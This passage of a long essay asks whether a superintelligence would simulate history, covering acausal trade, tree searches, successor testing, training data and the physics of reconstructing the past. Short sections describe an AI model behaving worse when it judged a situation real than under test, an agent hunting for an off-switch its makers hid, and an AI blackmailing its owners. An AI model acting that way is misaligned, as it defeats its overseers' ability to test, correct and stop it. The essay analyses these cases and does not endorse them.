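Acausal trade also requires the agent to care about what happens in places it can't reach. Bostrom discusses *indexical* goals, which refer to the agent that has them. For example, many superintelligences might have the goal "I want high reward", but each would want it for itself. A partner that can never reach such an agent can't give it any reward, so the agent gains nothing from trading with that partner, however well it understands it.

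### Tallinn's tree search

The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, described how a superintelligence might search for others to communicate with. Because light is slow and some parts of the universe are out of reach, he suggests that it could simulate other superintelligences and talk to the simulations. It doesn't know which ones to simulate, so it tries many and picks the ones that seem most interesting or useful. Many of them will have most of their past in common, and it would be wasteful to compute the same past repeatedly. Tallinn's solution is what programmers call a tree search:

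1. Simulate one history until it produces a superintelligence, saving the state of the simulated world at each step.
2. Go back to the last state before the end, change something, and run the final step again. This gives a second superintelligence with almost the same past.
3. After trying the variations at that point, go back one step further, change something there, and run forward again.
4. Continue in this way until the search has worked back to the beginning.

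Tallinn compares this to making a film, then erasing the last frame and drawing it differently, then erasing the last two frames, and so on.

Suppose that a history takes ten steps and can go either of two ways at each step. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ complete histories, and running each from the beginning would take $1{,}024 \times 10 = 10{,}240$ simulated steps. If histories share whatever past they have in common, the simulator needs two versions of the first step, four of the second, and so on:

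$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}046$$

That is about a fifth of the work, and the simulator never has to store more than ten states at a time. Half of the branches, 1,024 of 2,046, are in the last step. With ten possibilities at each step instead of two, about 90% would be.

Tallinn points out that the number of simulated moments grows exponentially towards the arrival of superintelligence, and he uses this to explain why someone might find themselves living just before that event. A tree of simulations that began in the Bronze Age would run through the Roman Empire a few times and the twenty-first century an enormous number of times, so an agent could search for partners this way while hardly simulating Rome.

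A tree search may misrepresent how common each outcome is. If the first step largely settles which kind of superintelligence appears, the 1,024 histories amount to little more than two separate cases. This may not matter to an agent that only wants an interesting partner. But one that wants to know how common hostile superintelligences are would have to vary the early steps much more, and would save less computation by sharing them.

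A commenter on *Our Reality* suggested another way to save computation, called *importance sampling*. The simulator does fewer runs from states that nearly always lead to the same result and more from states where small changes make a big difference. The commenter gave the example of testing a poker program. The tester could play 100 million random hands. Or the tester could play 100 hands from each of 100,000 deals, pick the 10,000 deals with the most varied results, and play another 1,000 hands from each of those. That makes 20 million hands, half of them from the deals where the result is most in doubt. Both the poker tester and a simulator of history would then have to weight the results by how often each kind of starting state comes up, or close contests would seem more common than they are.

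Tallinn's simulator runs each history past the arrival of superintelligence so that it can talk to the superintelligence that emerges. Miller and Turchin think it would be safer and use less computing power to simulate only the civilisation that builds the superintelligence. The simulator would then have to infer the superintelligence's goals from what its makers were doing. This is harder if the makers often fail to build what they intended, as Miller and Turchin expect.

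### The agent's own origins

Turchin and colleagues think a superintelligence would probably have an instrumental need to explore its own origins, mainly to learn about other superintelligences. It could simulate the period in which it arose, varying the starting conditions, to see what other superintelligences might have arisen instead. This would give it some evidence about which ones probably exist elsewhere, helping it prepare for rivals or choose partners for acausal trade.

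A superintelligence could sensibly start by simulating its own history, since it has far more evidence about that history than about any other. Suppose an agent that wants steel simulates variations of its history and finds that in three of every ten, its makers build an agent that wants aluminium instead. It has learned something about how easily its makers' plans could have gone differently, but much less about what a species with a different biology and economy would build.

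An agent might also want to reconstruct its origins. It may suspect that its makers hid an off-switch in it, and have to decide how much effort to put into looking for one. This would matter to an agent with almost any goal. But inspecting its own code and hardware would normally be a much more direct way to find out. A reconstruction would help only if the makers' intentions weren't visible in what they built.

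### Testing a successor

An agent may eventually have to decide whether to hand over power to an improved version of itself without knowing how that version will behave once it has power. Turchin and colleagues suggest testing new versions in simulations of the period when superintelligence arrives. If a new version takes over the simulated world and then pursues something other than the original goal, the agent can discard it. They also suggest that people might keep the first advanced AI inside a virtual world for similar reasons.

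An agent with almost any goal would find it useful to test a new version of itself in a simulated history, since it wants its successors to keep pursuing that goal. The test resembles a counterfactual run because it shows what would have happened if the new version had been there. But the history serves mostly as a setting, which has to be convincing enough that the new version doesn't realise it is being tested.

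There's some evidence for this difficulty. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, cites stress tests in which researchers told the AI model Claude to assess whether it was in a test before it acted. Claude behaved worse when it judged the situation to be real than when it judged it to be a test. An agent that used a crude test world could therefore approve a successor that behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. This is a reason to make the test world realistic, but not to make it historical. Since the successor will manage the future, a test world set in a plausible future would probably reveal more about how it will behave there.

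### Training data

An agent that learns from examples, as neural networks do, may run short of them. Turchin and colleagues suggest that it could simulate a world to produce more. Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, argues that anyone who simulated a universe would need a purpose that justified the resources, and gives training data and historical research as examples.

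Habdank describes in more detail how a simulator might learn from human lives. He takes the idea from robotics, where engineers train thousands of simulated robots at once and pool their experience to improve a single control program. In what he calls Simulation Theology, a being outside our world treats each human life as one trial of a shared mind, updates that mind with the results, and eventually puts it to work in the outside world. He proposes this worldview, without claiming it is true, because AI systems that believed it might behave better, and he wants researchers to test whether they would.

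In principle, training data could improve any decision the trained system later makes, by showing it which actions work in situations it hasn't met. A simulation can work out the consequences of what its builder put in, much as a chess program improves by playing against itself, but it can't supply facts about the outside world that the builder left out.

Robot engineers simulate floors, slopes and joints rather than the history of robotics, because a robot has to deal with those things. Simulated history would similarly be better training for an agent that expects to deal with something like historical societies than for one that wants to run a steelworks. In Habdank's scheme, lives that repeat what the shared mind already does well add almost nothing to the training, so a simulator would want varied worlds more than an accurate copy of any one past. Katsamakas thinks a project that took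 fifteen billion years to run would be a poor use of time, which gives a trainer good reason to start close to the period that interests it.

### What people would want on reflection

Designers might find it too hard to write down everything people value. They could instead give an agent the goal of doing whatever people would want after careful reflection, and describe a procedure for finding out what that is. This is called *indirect normativity*. The agent then has to decide what to do with the world, but it doesn't know what the procedure would recommend. It could find out by simulating particular people and letting them deliberate for a very long time.

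This use combines a reconstruction with a counterfactual run. The agent has to reconstruct the people accurately, since a slightly different person might reach a different conclusion. It then has to find out what they would have thought after considering the matter for a thousand years. For an agent with a goal of this kind, the answer affects almost everything else it does, so even a simulation that takes a lot of computation could be worth running. An agent that wants steel could learn what people would want on reflection and carry on as before, unless it had to bargain with them.

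A commenter on *Our Reality* proposed a related use that doesn't depend on caring about human wishes. A civilisation unsure of its own philosophy might simulate others to see how they approach the same problems. It could look for its own blind spots, or check whether advanced civilisations all arrive at the same values or the same theory of rational choice. Such a survey of possible histories could matter to any agent that isn't sure how it ought to make decisions. For example, acausal trade makes sense only on some theories of rational choice.

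Another commenter replied that it would be better to share knowledge with the simulated philosophers than to let them all do bad philosophy in ignorance. The proposer answered that some mistakes may be so attractive that people who have learned them can no longer see the alternative. A simulator worried that it had made such a mistake would want at least some histories to develop without its help. This seems a good reason to keep the histories independent, but it applies only if the simulator can recognise better philosophy.

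### Institutions and discoveries

Turchin and colleagues say that a superintelligence may be curious about human history, and they cite Preston Greene's view that many simulations would be historical experiments with different starting conditions. Curiosity wouldn't give an agent that wanted only steel enough reason to simulate history. But a superintelligence that governed a large population, or many semi-independent copies of itself, would have to choose institutions for them. It might want to know which ones tend to prevent civil wars, and how long they usually last.

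In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, Bostrom says that ancestor simulations would aim to recreate the general patterns that shape human-like histories, not to repeat one history exactly. An agent choosing a constitution could use those patterns without knowing details such as who killed a particular emperor, provided the people living under it resembled the simulated people in the ways that matter.

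Another proposal is to use counterfactual runs to assign credit for discoveries. The simplest method is to remove one contributor, rerun history, and see how much later the discovery comes. This can give badly wrong results when two people make the same discovery independently. If you remove either Isaac Newton or Gottfried Leibniz, the other still invents calculus, so the test gives neither of them any credit.

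The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this result. To calculate it, you imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each adds, and average over every possible order. Whichever of Newton and Leibniz joins first adds calculus and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The method needs many more runs, because the simulator has to know what every possible group would have achieved. Twenty contributors form 1,048,576 possible groups (including the empty one), whereas removing each person in turn and comparing the results with the full history takes only 21 runs. Chance also affects history, so the simulator would have to repeat each run several times. It could do far less work by estimating the average from a random selection of orders.

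It's harder to say what decision would improve if a superintelligence knew exactly how to divide the credit for calculus. Rewarding Newton now can't make him work harder. An agent might still care about the credit because its final goal includes fairness to the dead, or because it has promised to reward people who contribute. It might also want to know what produces discoveries in general, for instance whether to train a few outstanding researchers or many ordinary ones. In that case, it would probably learn more from a survey of many scientific communities than from settling the credit for calculus.

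### How many runs each use would need

Turchin and colleagues guess at numbers for some of these uses, without giving calculations to support them. They also describe their overall conclusion about which simulations are most probable as very tentative.

| Use | Guess by Turchin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Keeping the first advanced AI in a virtual world | 10 to thousands |
| A hostile early AI simulating its owners, to defeat or blackmail them | 10 to thousands |
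| Working out what humans would want | Just a few |
| Training data | Probably not very many |
| Making hostile superintelligences unsure whether they are in a simulation | Perhaps trillions |
| Bringing back the dead | Once |

Only one of these uses calls for an enormous number of simulations. It involves simulating every possible hostile superintelligence so often that a real one would suspect it was in a simulation and be afraid to harm the people around it. The purpose is to influence what other agents believe, and the simulator doesn't have to learn anything from the runs.

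An agent that wants knowledge can often stop much sooner. If 20% of civilisations produce an expanding superintelligence, a sample of 1,000 independent runs would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure. Halving that error would take four times as many runs. Rare outcomes also require more runs. If something happens in one civilisation in a million, the simulator needs about 100 million ordinary runs to see it 100 times. More runs won't correct errors in the model, however, such as a misunderstanding of how arms races start.

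### Which uses survive a change of goals

The argument from the value of knowledge is supposed to work for nearly any final goal, but most of these proposals assume an agent with large ambitions and a very long future. Consider four agents that want different things:

- The first wants as much steel on Earth as possible in ten years' time.
- The second wants one particular reef to survive for as long as possible.
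- The third wants as many reefs on Earth as possible, also for as long as possible.
- The fourth wants reefs wherever in the universe they can exist.

| Use of simulated history | Whose past | Steel in ten years | One reef | Reefs on Earth | Reefs anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rivals | Others' | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Finding partners out of reach | Others' | No | No | No | Yes |
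| Looking for hidden flaws in itself | Its own | If quick | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a successor | Any realistic world | If it builds one in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Any useful world | If quick | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Human wishes on reflection | Its makers' | No | No | No | No |
| Credit for discoveries | Its makers' | No | No | No | No |

The steel agent can almost completely ignore the rest of the universe. If it starts building today, the news will take more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, even at the speed of light, and any response will take at least as long to come back. Only the three stars of Alpha Centauri are close enough for a response to arrive within ten years. A rival already on its way could arrive by coincidence, but the agent would be foolish to spend much of its short future on that possibility.

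An agent that cares only about Earth has the same reason to estimate its rivals as an agent with cosmic ambitions. For example, an agent that wants reefs on Earth for the next billion years has no interest in aliens for their own sake, but aliens could come to Earth and destroy the reefs. It has no reason to look for partners that can never affect Earth, though, because they can't do anything for its reefs.

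The agent with one reef is a less obvious case because, although it's also vulnerable to rivals, it may have nothing else to spend its resources on. If it would build the strongest defences it could regardless of the survey's results, learning the number of rivals wouldn't change how much it spent. It might still want to know what kind of attack to expect. Bostrom calls goals *resource-satiable* when a moderate amount of resources is enough to mostly achieve them. He thinks human values are like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with satiable goals has less to gain from new territory and a lot to lose if someone takes what it has, so it would probably use historical simulations mainly to learn about threats.

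Agents that think they may be in a simulation are a possible exception. Habdank describes Bostrom's idea of *anthropic capture*, in which an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals behaves in the way it expects its simulators to reward. If the one-reef agent thought it might be in a simulation, it would have a reason to find out who runs simulations and what they want, and it could try to do that by simulating civilisations that might go on to run some. But if it is in a simulation, its evidence about what civilisations are like comes from whoever built the simulation, and it can't easily tell how far to trust that evidence.

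Human wishes and credit are marked "no" in every column because all four agents want only steel or reefs. A fifth agent that aimed to do what people would want on reflection would have a strong reason to simulate people, even if its horizon were short and its interests were limited to Earth, but that reason applies only to agents with that goal.

Testing a successor and looking for hidden flaws are useful to the widest range of agents, but they depend least on simulated history. An agent could test a successor in an invented world and look for flaws by reading its own code. Estimating rivals depends much more on history, and it's useful to agents with many different goals, as long as they expect to exist for a long time and a rival could take something they care about. The argument from the value of knowledge is therefore strongest for these agents.

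These agents would mainly want to know about the pasts of others. Their own past would interest them as a well-documented example and as a check on whether their models work. An agent could have a complete record of Earth's history and still not know how often civilisations it has never observed build a dangerous superintelligence.

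## How much of the past could be recovered without simulating it

The complete-record objection assumes that a superintelligence would have full informational access to the past. This could mean any of three things:

- It has read every surviving record, including ones that nobody made on purpose, such as pollen in lake mud.
- It knows the laws of nature and the complete physical state of everything now within its reach, and works out the past from these.
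- It has a running record, which somebody kept as the events happened.

A superintelligence could probably read every surviving record, and it could keep a fairly detailed record from now on. It probably couldn't know the complete physical state of its surroundings. But lost information, such as the words of a letter that burned in the fifth century and left no copy, could be recovered only from that physical state, if at all.

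### What the surviving records leave out

*The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013) distinguishes passive records, such as rock strata, fossils and old buildings, from memory records, which have an index for finding the information again. A superintelligence could learn much more from passive records than we do. For example, it might examine every surviving Roman coin, work out which coins came from the same die, and estimate how much money each mint struck in a given year.

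But records decay. *Memory and entropy* (Rovelli, 2020) explains how traces form and disappear using the example of a room where fast-moving balls occasionally hit pendulums that hang almost still. If you see one pendulum swinging widely, you can infer that a ball hit it. Once friction has damped the swing, you can't tell that anything ever hit it. A trace lasts only until whatever carries it returns to equilibrium, which might take hours for a footprint on a beach and billions of years for a crater on the Moon.

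If half of the remaining documents of some kind are lost each century, about one in 33,000 is left after fifteen centuries. The survivors are also a biased sample. *Disappearing Without a Trace* (2023) makes this point about the early universe, whose surviving records are the unusually robust ones. It also applies to Rome, where a law carved in stone was more likely to survive than a note on a wax tablet.

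Scientists reconstruct past weather by combining old measurements with physical models, and they have less evidence to work with the further back they go. *Confronting Contemporary Seasonality Changes in East Asian Tropical Cyclone Landfalls* (2025) describes three such reconstructions. One uses extensive observations from 1940 onwards, and another covers 1806 to 2015 using surface pressure and sea temperature. The third gives monthly values back to 1421, but in regions with few records, such as the tropical Pacific, observations barely constrain it before the nineteenth century.

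Reconstructions from thin evidence can be badly wrong. Krueger, Schenk and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistencies between long-term trends in storminess derived from the 20CR reanalysis*, compared one such reconstruction with pressure measurements from a well-observed part of the Northeast Atlantic. The two showed opposite trends in storminess for the first half of the twentieth century. Krueger and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the reconstruction drew on more observations for later years.

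A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes of this sort, but it couldn't infer details that left no evidence. Suppose the burned letter was 1,000 characters long and each character carried about one bit of information, roughly the rate for English prose. If the general's later movements reveal which of 1,000 kinds of order he received, they supply about 10 bits. The superintelligence would know the gist of the letter but lack about 990 bits of its wording.

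### Running the laws of nature backwards

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the state of every particle at one moment, and can analyse all of this. Neither the past nor the future would be uncertain to it. A superintelligence would have to be something like this intellect, now called Laplace's demon, to infer what happened in the fifth century from the present physical state of the world.

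Physics gives the idea some support. Nearly all microscopic processes would obey the same laws if they ran backwards. A film of two billiard balls colliding, played in reverse, also shows a collision that obeys those laws. Most physicists also think that microscopic processes never destroy information. So when the letter burned, any difference in its wording became a difference in the exact motions of the smoke, the ash, the air and the light of the flames. An agent that knew all of these exactly could in principle work out what the letter said.

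A superintelligence would have to collect the data that Laplace supposed his intellect already had, and some of those data are gone. Light that left Rome in 468 is now more than 1,500 light years away, and nothing can overtake it. *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* (Hartle, 1997) gives the example of a dust grain in deep space, which scatters about 100 billion photons of background radiation every second. Hartle is discussing the quantum information that these photons carry off, but his conclusion applies to any information carried by light. Such information can't be recovered unless someone arranged beforehand to catch it, because it "left earlier at the speed of light".

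A little light does come back. Astronomers have studied the supernova of 1572 using light that reflected off dust clouds and reached us more than four centuries late. But a supernova is extremely bright. A person standing in full sunlight in Rome would send about one photon an hour to a mirror as wide as the Earth and 780 light years away, and very few of those photons would return to us. Heat from the burning letter spread through the air and the walls, and the Earth soon radiated it into space too, as infrared light.

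For the matter that stayed behind, the problem is instead the amount of detail. Going by the measured entropy of water, specifying the state of the molecules in a glass of water takes about $10^{26}$ bits, or about 12 bits per molecule. If a storage device also held about 12 bits per molecule, a full description of the Earth would need a device roughly as big as the Earth.

Quantum mechanics adds further limits. Nobody can measure a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. Hartle shows that the present quantum state is enough to calculate the probabilities of future events, but calculating the probabilities of past events generally also requires a theory of the universe's initial state. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers a superintelligent demon that can measure every macroscopic quantity in the universe. If some quantum states date back to the early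 universe and no macroscopic event accounts for them, even this demon would be uncertain about them and couldn't assign probabilities to the possibilities.

### How fast errors grow

Suppose the agent settles for an approximate description of the present. It then has to worry about chaos, which makes small differences between two states grow exponentially. If an error doubles every $\tau$ days, an initial error $\varepsilon_0$ grows after $t$ days to

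$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 \times 2^{t/\tau}$$

If an error doubles every day, it grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ in ten days, so a temperature error of a thousandth of a degree becomes about one degree.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 days | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 2 days | 32 times | 33,000 times |
| 5.8 days | 3.3 times | 36 times |

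Weather models show error doubling times across this range. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports about 1.5 to 2.3 days for a group of AI weather models. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) fine-tuned the starting conditions of another AI model, GraphCast. Its errors doubled in about a day at first and every 5.8 days later on, though Vonich and Hakim caution that the slower figure isn't the atmosphere's own rate.

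If errors double every day, each extra ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate, and a full year requires an improvement by a factor of about $10^{110}$. For comparison, the observable universe is about $10^{62}$ times as wide as the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down.

Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because very small errors can grow much faster than larger ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measuring the starting state therefore helps less than the one before.

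Friction and the spread of heat make working backwards from the present harder still. If two baths start at 40 and 41 degrees in a room where the temperature difference between water and air halves every hour, then after ten hours the baths differ by only about a thousandth of a degree. To work out which was hotter, we would have to measure them more finely than that, and any measurement error doubles with each hour we calculate backwards. When researchers run physics-based models of such systems in reverse, tiny errors likewise grow rapidly until the calculation breaks down.

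Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer yesterday's weather from today's by giving it pairs of atmospheric states in reverse order. It remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forecasting network remained skilful for 9.1 days into the future. They think it works because the training data leave out small, fast processes. In a simpler mathematical system, where they could train networks on every scale of motion, the backward predictions blew up, as expected from the physics. An agent can therefore recover a blurred picture of last week's weather from today's, but this is little help in reconstructing 468.

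The past positions of the planets are much easier to recover. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) gives the solar system a Lyapunov time (the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold) of roughly five million years. Calculating back to 468 magnifies an error by only about 0.03%, so we can work out where Mars was on the night the Roman fleet burned.

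In their own experiments, they simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses, starting from rest, until one mass escaped for good, then ran each simulation backwards to see whether it returned to its starting point. At close to ordinary computer precision, about half failed. Ten extra decimal places of accuracy roughly halved the number of failures. They applied this result to trios of black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun, that start about three light years apart with almost no overall rotation. Up to 5% of these trios would need accuracy finer than the Planck length for the reversed simulation to return to its starting point.

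The inaccurate runs still gave the right statistics. Individual trios broke up at very different times in the least and most accurate simulations, but Boekholt and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two overall distributions of breakup times. If human societies are similar in this respect, which nobody has shown, an agent might be unable to reconstruct a particular history but still learn how often histories of that kind turn out a certain way.

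### Why many pasts fit one present

If an agent could track every molecule exactly, two different pasts would never lead to the same present, but at any level of detail it could actually measure, they do. For example, if one bath is filled with hot water and another with lukewarm water, both will be at room temperature two days later, and the agent couldn't use a thermometer to work out which had been hotter. Similarly, a paymaster who ran out of coin in March may have left the same coins in the ground as one who ran out in April.

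Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, make this precise using entropy as a measure of uncertainty. The average uncertainty about the starting state, once you've seen the final state, is

$$\langle S_R\rangle = S_0 + \langle S_T\rangle - S_t$$

Here $S_0$ is your uncertainty about the starting state before you see the final state, $\langle S_T\rangle$ is how uncertain the final state would be if you knew the starting state, and $S_t$ is how uncertain it is if you don't. Suppose there are eight equally likely starting states, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and a fixed rule sends each pair of them to its own final state, giving four equally likely final states, or 2 bits. Since the starting state determines the final state, $\langle S_T\rangle$ is zero, and seeing the final state leaves $3 + 0 - 2 = 1$ bit of uncertainty. You know which pair the system started in, but not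 which member of the pair. If the system eventually settles into the same equilibrium from every starting state, seeing the final state doesn't reduce your uncertainty about the starting state.

Some systems keep better evidence of their past. When particles roll away from near the top of a hill, small differences in where they start become large differences in where they end up. Rupprecht and Vural found that the particles' positions still carry information about the starting point no matter how much time passes. In a simple equation that can behave either regularly or chaotically, retrodiction worked best at the transition to chaos. Chaos ruins calculations that start from a slightly wrong present, but it also gives small past events large effects that an agent might detect. The agent would then have difficulty working out which small event was responsible, since many could have had a similar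 effect.

The agent also needs some way to choose among the pasts that fit the evidence. Ordinary statistical reasoning gives absurd results when applied backwards. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) discusses this problem under the name "disastrous retrodictions". For a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water, statistical reasoning correctly predicts that more of the ice will have melted in ten minutes. But because the laws of physics work in both directions of time, the same reasoning implies that more of the ice was probably melted ten minutes ago too, and that the cube has been forming by chance out of warm water. It also implies that a Roman chronicle is more likely to be an accidental arrangement of ink than the work of a Roman.

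Many philosophers deal with this by assuming the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes how this assumption explains why records are reliable. It draws on the philosopher David Albert, whom *Quantum Field Theory as a Faithful Image of Nature* (2015) quotes as saying that we know rather little of the past by retrodiction and most of it from records. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) argues that we don't need a special assumption about the beginning. It says we should ask which past would make our present typical, instead of which past is typical given our present. For example, we infer a dinosaur from a dinosaur bone because dinosaurs normally leave bones.

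Either way, the agent has to start with a possible past and work out what it would have led to.

### Retrodiction often means simulation

Cosmologists already study the past this way. McAlpine, Jasche and colleagues (2025), in *The Manticore Project I*, used a catalogue of about 69,000 galaxies to infer how matter was distributed in our region of the early universe. Their program, BORG, simulates how a proposed early distribution would develop up to the present, compares the result with the catalogue, adjusts the proposal, and repeats. They then took fifty early distributions that fitted the data and ran a more accurate simulation from each. Fourteen well-known galaxy clusters appeared within one degree of their true positions in the sky. The method can't resolve early structure finer than about 13 million light years, so they filled in the smaller details at random.

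Doeser, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROBIN-PIP* that BORG never runs time backwards because galaxy surveys are too incomplete and noisy to determine a unique starting point. They also warn that a wrong early universe can fit the data if an error in how the program relates galaxies to the surrounding matter compensates for it.

For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim looked for the atmospheric state from which the weather model GraphCast would best reproduce the following two weeks. They ran the model, compared the result with what actually happened, adjusted the starting state and tried again, hundreds of times. On average, the error at ten days fell by 86%. But when they put the same starting states into a different weather model, the improvement was at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had therefore compensated for GraphCast's own flaws instead of bringing the starting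 state closer to the true weather. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong model of Roman politics could likewise produce a false history of the fifth century that accounts for every coin and text.

To work out how Rome fell, a superintelligence would probably run a reconstruction, testing possible versions of the fifth century against the surviving evidence. I. J. Good's theorem about free information assumes that an agent knows how likely each possible past was to produce the evidence, because it can't update without knowing this. Deducing the past from its traces may therefore require a very large set of historical simulations. If a superintelligence got its knowledge that way, having that knowledge can't be a reason never to run them, though it might be a reason to stop.

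Some methods can recover facts about the past with little or no simulation. Counting tree rings involves none, and calculating where Mars used to be involves hardly any. The network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained computes yesterday's weather directly from today's, without trying out possible earlier states. But the more a question depends on what particular people thought and decided, the harder it is to avoid simulating candidate histories, and the more detailed those histories have to be.

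### Could anyone infer a dead person's mind?

People who hope to bring back the dead disagree about whether enough evidence survives to reconstruct them. Optimists point to DNA, letters, photographs and the memories of friends and relatives, which a future civilisation might read directly from their brains. They also think a mind may take much less information to describe than the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses suggest. One estimate is 10 billion bits, on the grounds that this would cover everything a person reads, hears, says and thinks in words over a lifetime.

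Sceptics reply that if the surviving evidence contains too little information to single out a person, no amount of computation can supply the rest. Suppose a man who died in the 1950s left 30,000 words of letters and a recoverable genome. Compressed, the letters come to perhaps half a million bits, and the differences between his genome and other people's come to about 30 million. Together, that is about 0.3% of the optimists' lowest estimate. Books he is known to have read and people who knew him could supply some of the rest, but probably not what he thought about when he was alone.

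Sceptics point out that a simulation of the past would soon diverge from what actually happened. Delaying a conversation by a few seconds can change when a couple conceives, and therefore which child they have. Within a few generations, the simulation would contain none of the people who actually lived. Optimists answer that the simulator could use surviving documents and DNA to steer each run back towards the known facts. This would keep the right people in the simulation, but it wouldn't reveal facts about them that left no evidence.

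The optimists ultimately rely on the claim that being the same person is a matter of degree, and that a reconstruction succeeds if it satisfies everyone who remembers the original. That may be good enough for a grieving family, but it doesn't help a superintelligence find out what the person really thought, because thousands of different minds might satisfy the family equally well.

### A civilisation that starts recording itself

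A running record avoids these problems if someone starts it early enough. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli argues that fixing an amount of information $I$ about the past raises entropy by at least about $kI$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For a record on the scale of human life, this minimum is tiny. Suppose a civilisation records a megabyte of video and sound every second for each of 8 billion people. In a year, that makes about $2 \times 10^{24}$ bits. At room temperature, Rovelli's minimum corresponds to about 6 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm a cup of tea by five or six degrees. Real equipment would use vastly more energy, but the laws of physics clearly allow such a record. Describing one glass of water molecule by molecule, at a single moment, takes about fifty times as many bits as the whole year's record.

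A civilisation could have a nearly complete record of what people said and did, though not of what every molecule was doing. It wouldn't have a complete record of what people thought unless it also recorded their brains.

Suppose a civilisation starts recording the state of the world on 1 January 2100. With methods like today's, it could use the first day's data to reconstruct the large-scale weather of the last week of 2099. People alive at the time would remember parts of the previous century, and the civilisation could copy every document and scan every ruin before they decayed any further. But the recording would add nothing about the fifth century. Writing is about 5,000 years old, which is less than 2% of the time our species has existed. Demographers estimate, very roughly, that 110 to 120 billion people have ever been born. Even if the recording had started today, more than nine in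 ten of them would have died before it began.

A superintelligence would probably find the years just before its own creation better documented than any earlier period, because its makers kept their code, messages and test results on computers. It could have detailed records of how its makers built it but only fragmentary evidence of how Rome fell.

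## Whether a complete record of the past would make simulation unnecessary

People who doubt that a superintelligence would simulate history sometimes put their case as a dilemma. If the agent doesn't know enough about the past to simulate it accurately, small errors will spread until the simulated history has little in common with the real one, and the agent can't learn about the real one from it. If the agent does know enough, it already knows whatever it hoped to find out.

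Suppose an agent suspects that a harvest in 32 BC had a lasting effect on Rome. The harvest in its simulation will almost certainly differ from the real one unless the agent knew what the real harvest was like before running the simulation.

This dilemma is harder to answer than Gleiser's claim that advanced minds would already have collected enough knowledge of their past. A superintelligence probably couldn't get full access to the past, but the dilemma is meant to apply however much the agent knows. It relies on the principle that a simulation can produce only what the simulator put into it.

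People who expect historical simulations reply that known facts can rule out candidate histories, that each round of simulation can improve the next, and that many of the questions are about probabilities.

### Using a riot to find out about a harvest

Suppose a chronicle mentions a riot in a Roman town, but nobody recorded whether that year's harvest was good. Harvests in the region were good about half the time, so the agent thinks a good harvest is 50% likely before it considers the riot. It then simulates the town 2,000 times, with a good harvest in half of the runs and a bad one in the other half.

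| Simulated harvest | Riot | No riot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Bad | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Since there was a riot, the agent discards the 1,300 runs without one. Of the 700 that remain, only 100 had a good harvest, so the chance of a good harvest falls from 50% to about 14%. This is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{riot}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{1}{7}$$

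The agent learns from how often riots follow each kind of harvest across the 2,000 simulated towns, so none of them has to match the real one. The real baker may have had a son where the simulated bakers have daughters. The dilemma is right that the agent would learn nothing if it picked one run and read the harvest off it. Statisticians call this use of many runs approximate Bayesian computation, and geneticists have used it since the 1990s to infer the past growth of populations from the DNA of living people.

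The agent can run a random sample of the possible histories instead of examining them all. Suppose there are 1,000 other yes-or-no facts about the town that have nothing to do with riots. Then there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, versions of the town with a good harvest and as many with a bad one. Ruling out all but one in a billion billion would still leave more than anyone could examine. But the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of histories, just as a pollster can survey 1,000 people whether the country has five million voters or five hundred million. With 2,000 runs, the agent's estimate will usually be within two or three percentage points of what its model implies.

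The sceptic is right if the agent wants to know those 1,000 other facts. They have no connection with the riot, so the runs leave the agent as uncertain about each as before. For the same reason, no number of runs would recover the wording of the burned letter.

The result also depends on whether the simulated people riot for the reasons that real people did. If riots actually followed 40% of good harvests, the probability that the harvest was good would be 40%, and simulating two million more towns would only make the agent more confident in its wrong answer of 14%. So the agent needs to be right about what makes people riot, even if it can safely get details like the baker's children wrong. The starting odds matter too. If nine harvests in ten were good, a good harvest would still be 60% likely after the riot.

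### Forcing the known facts and repeating the runs

Throwing away runs that don't match the known facts wastes a lot of computation when there are many such facts. If there are thirty unrelated facts and each occurs in half of the runs, only about one run in a billion will match them all. The agent could instead force each run to match the facts, which is how some people hope to bring back the dead. *Resurrection through simulation*, a forum post, proposes this method, and *You Only Live Twice* credits Jacob Cannell with outlining the idea on LessWrong in 2012.

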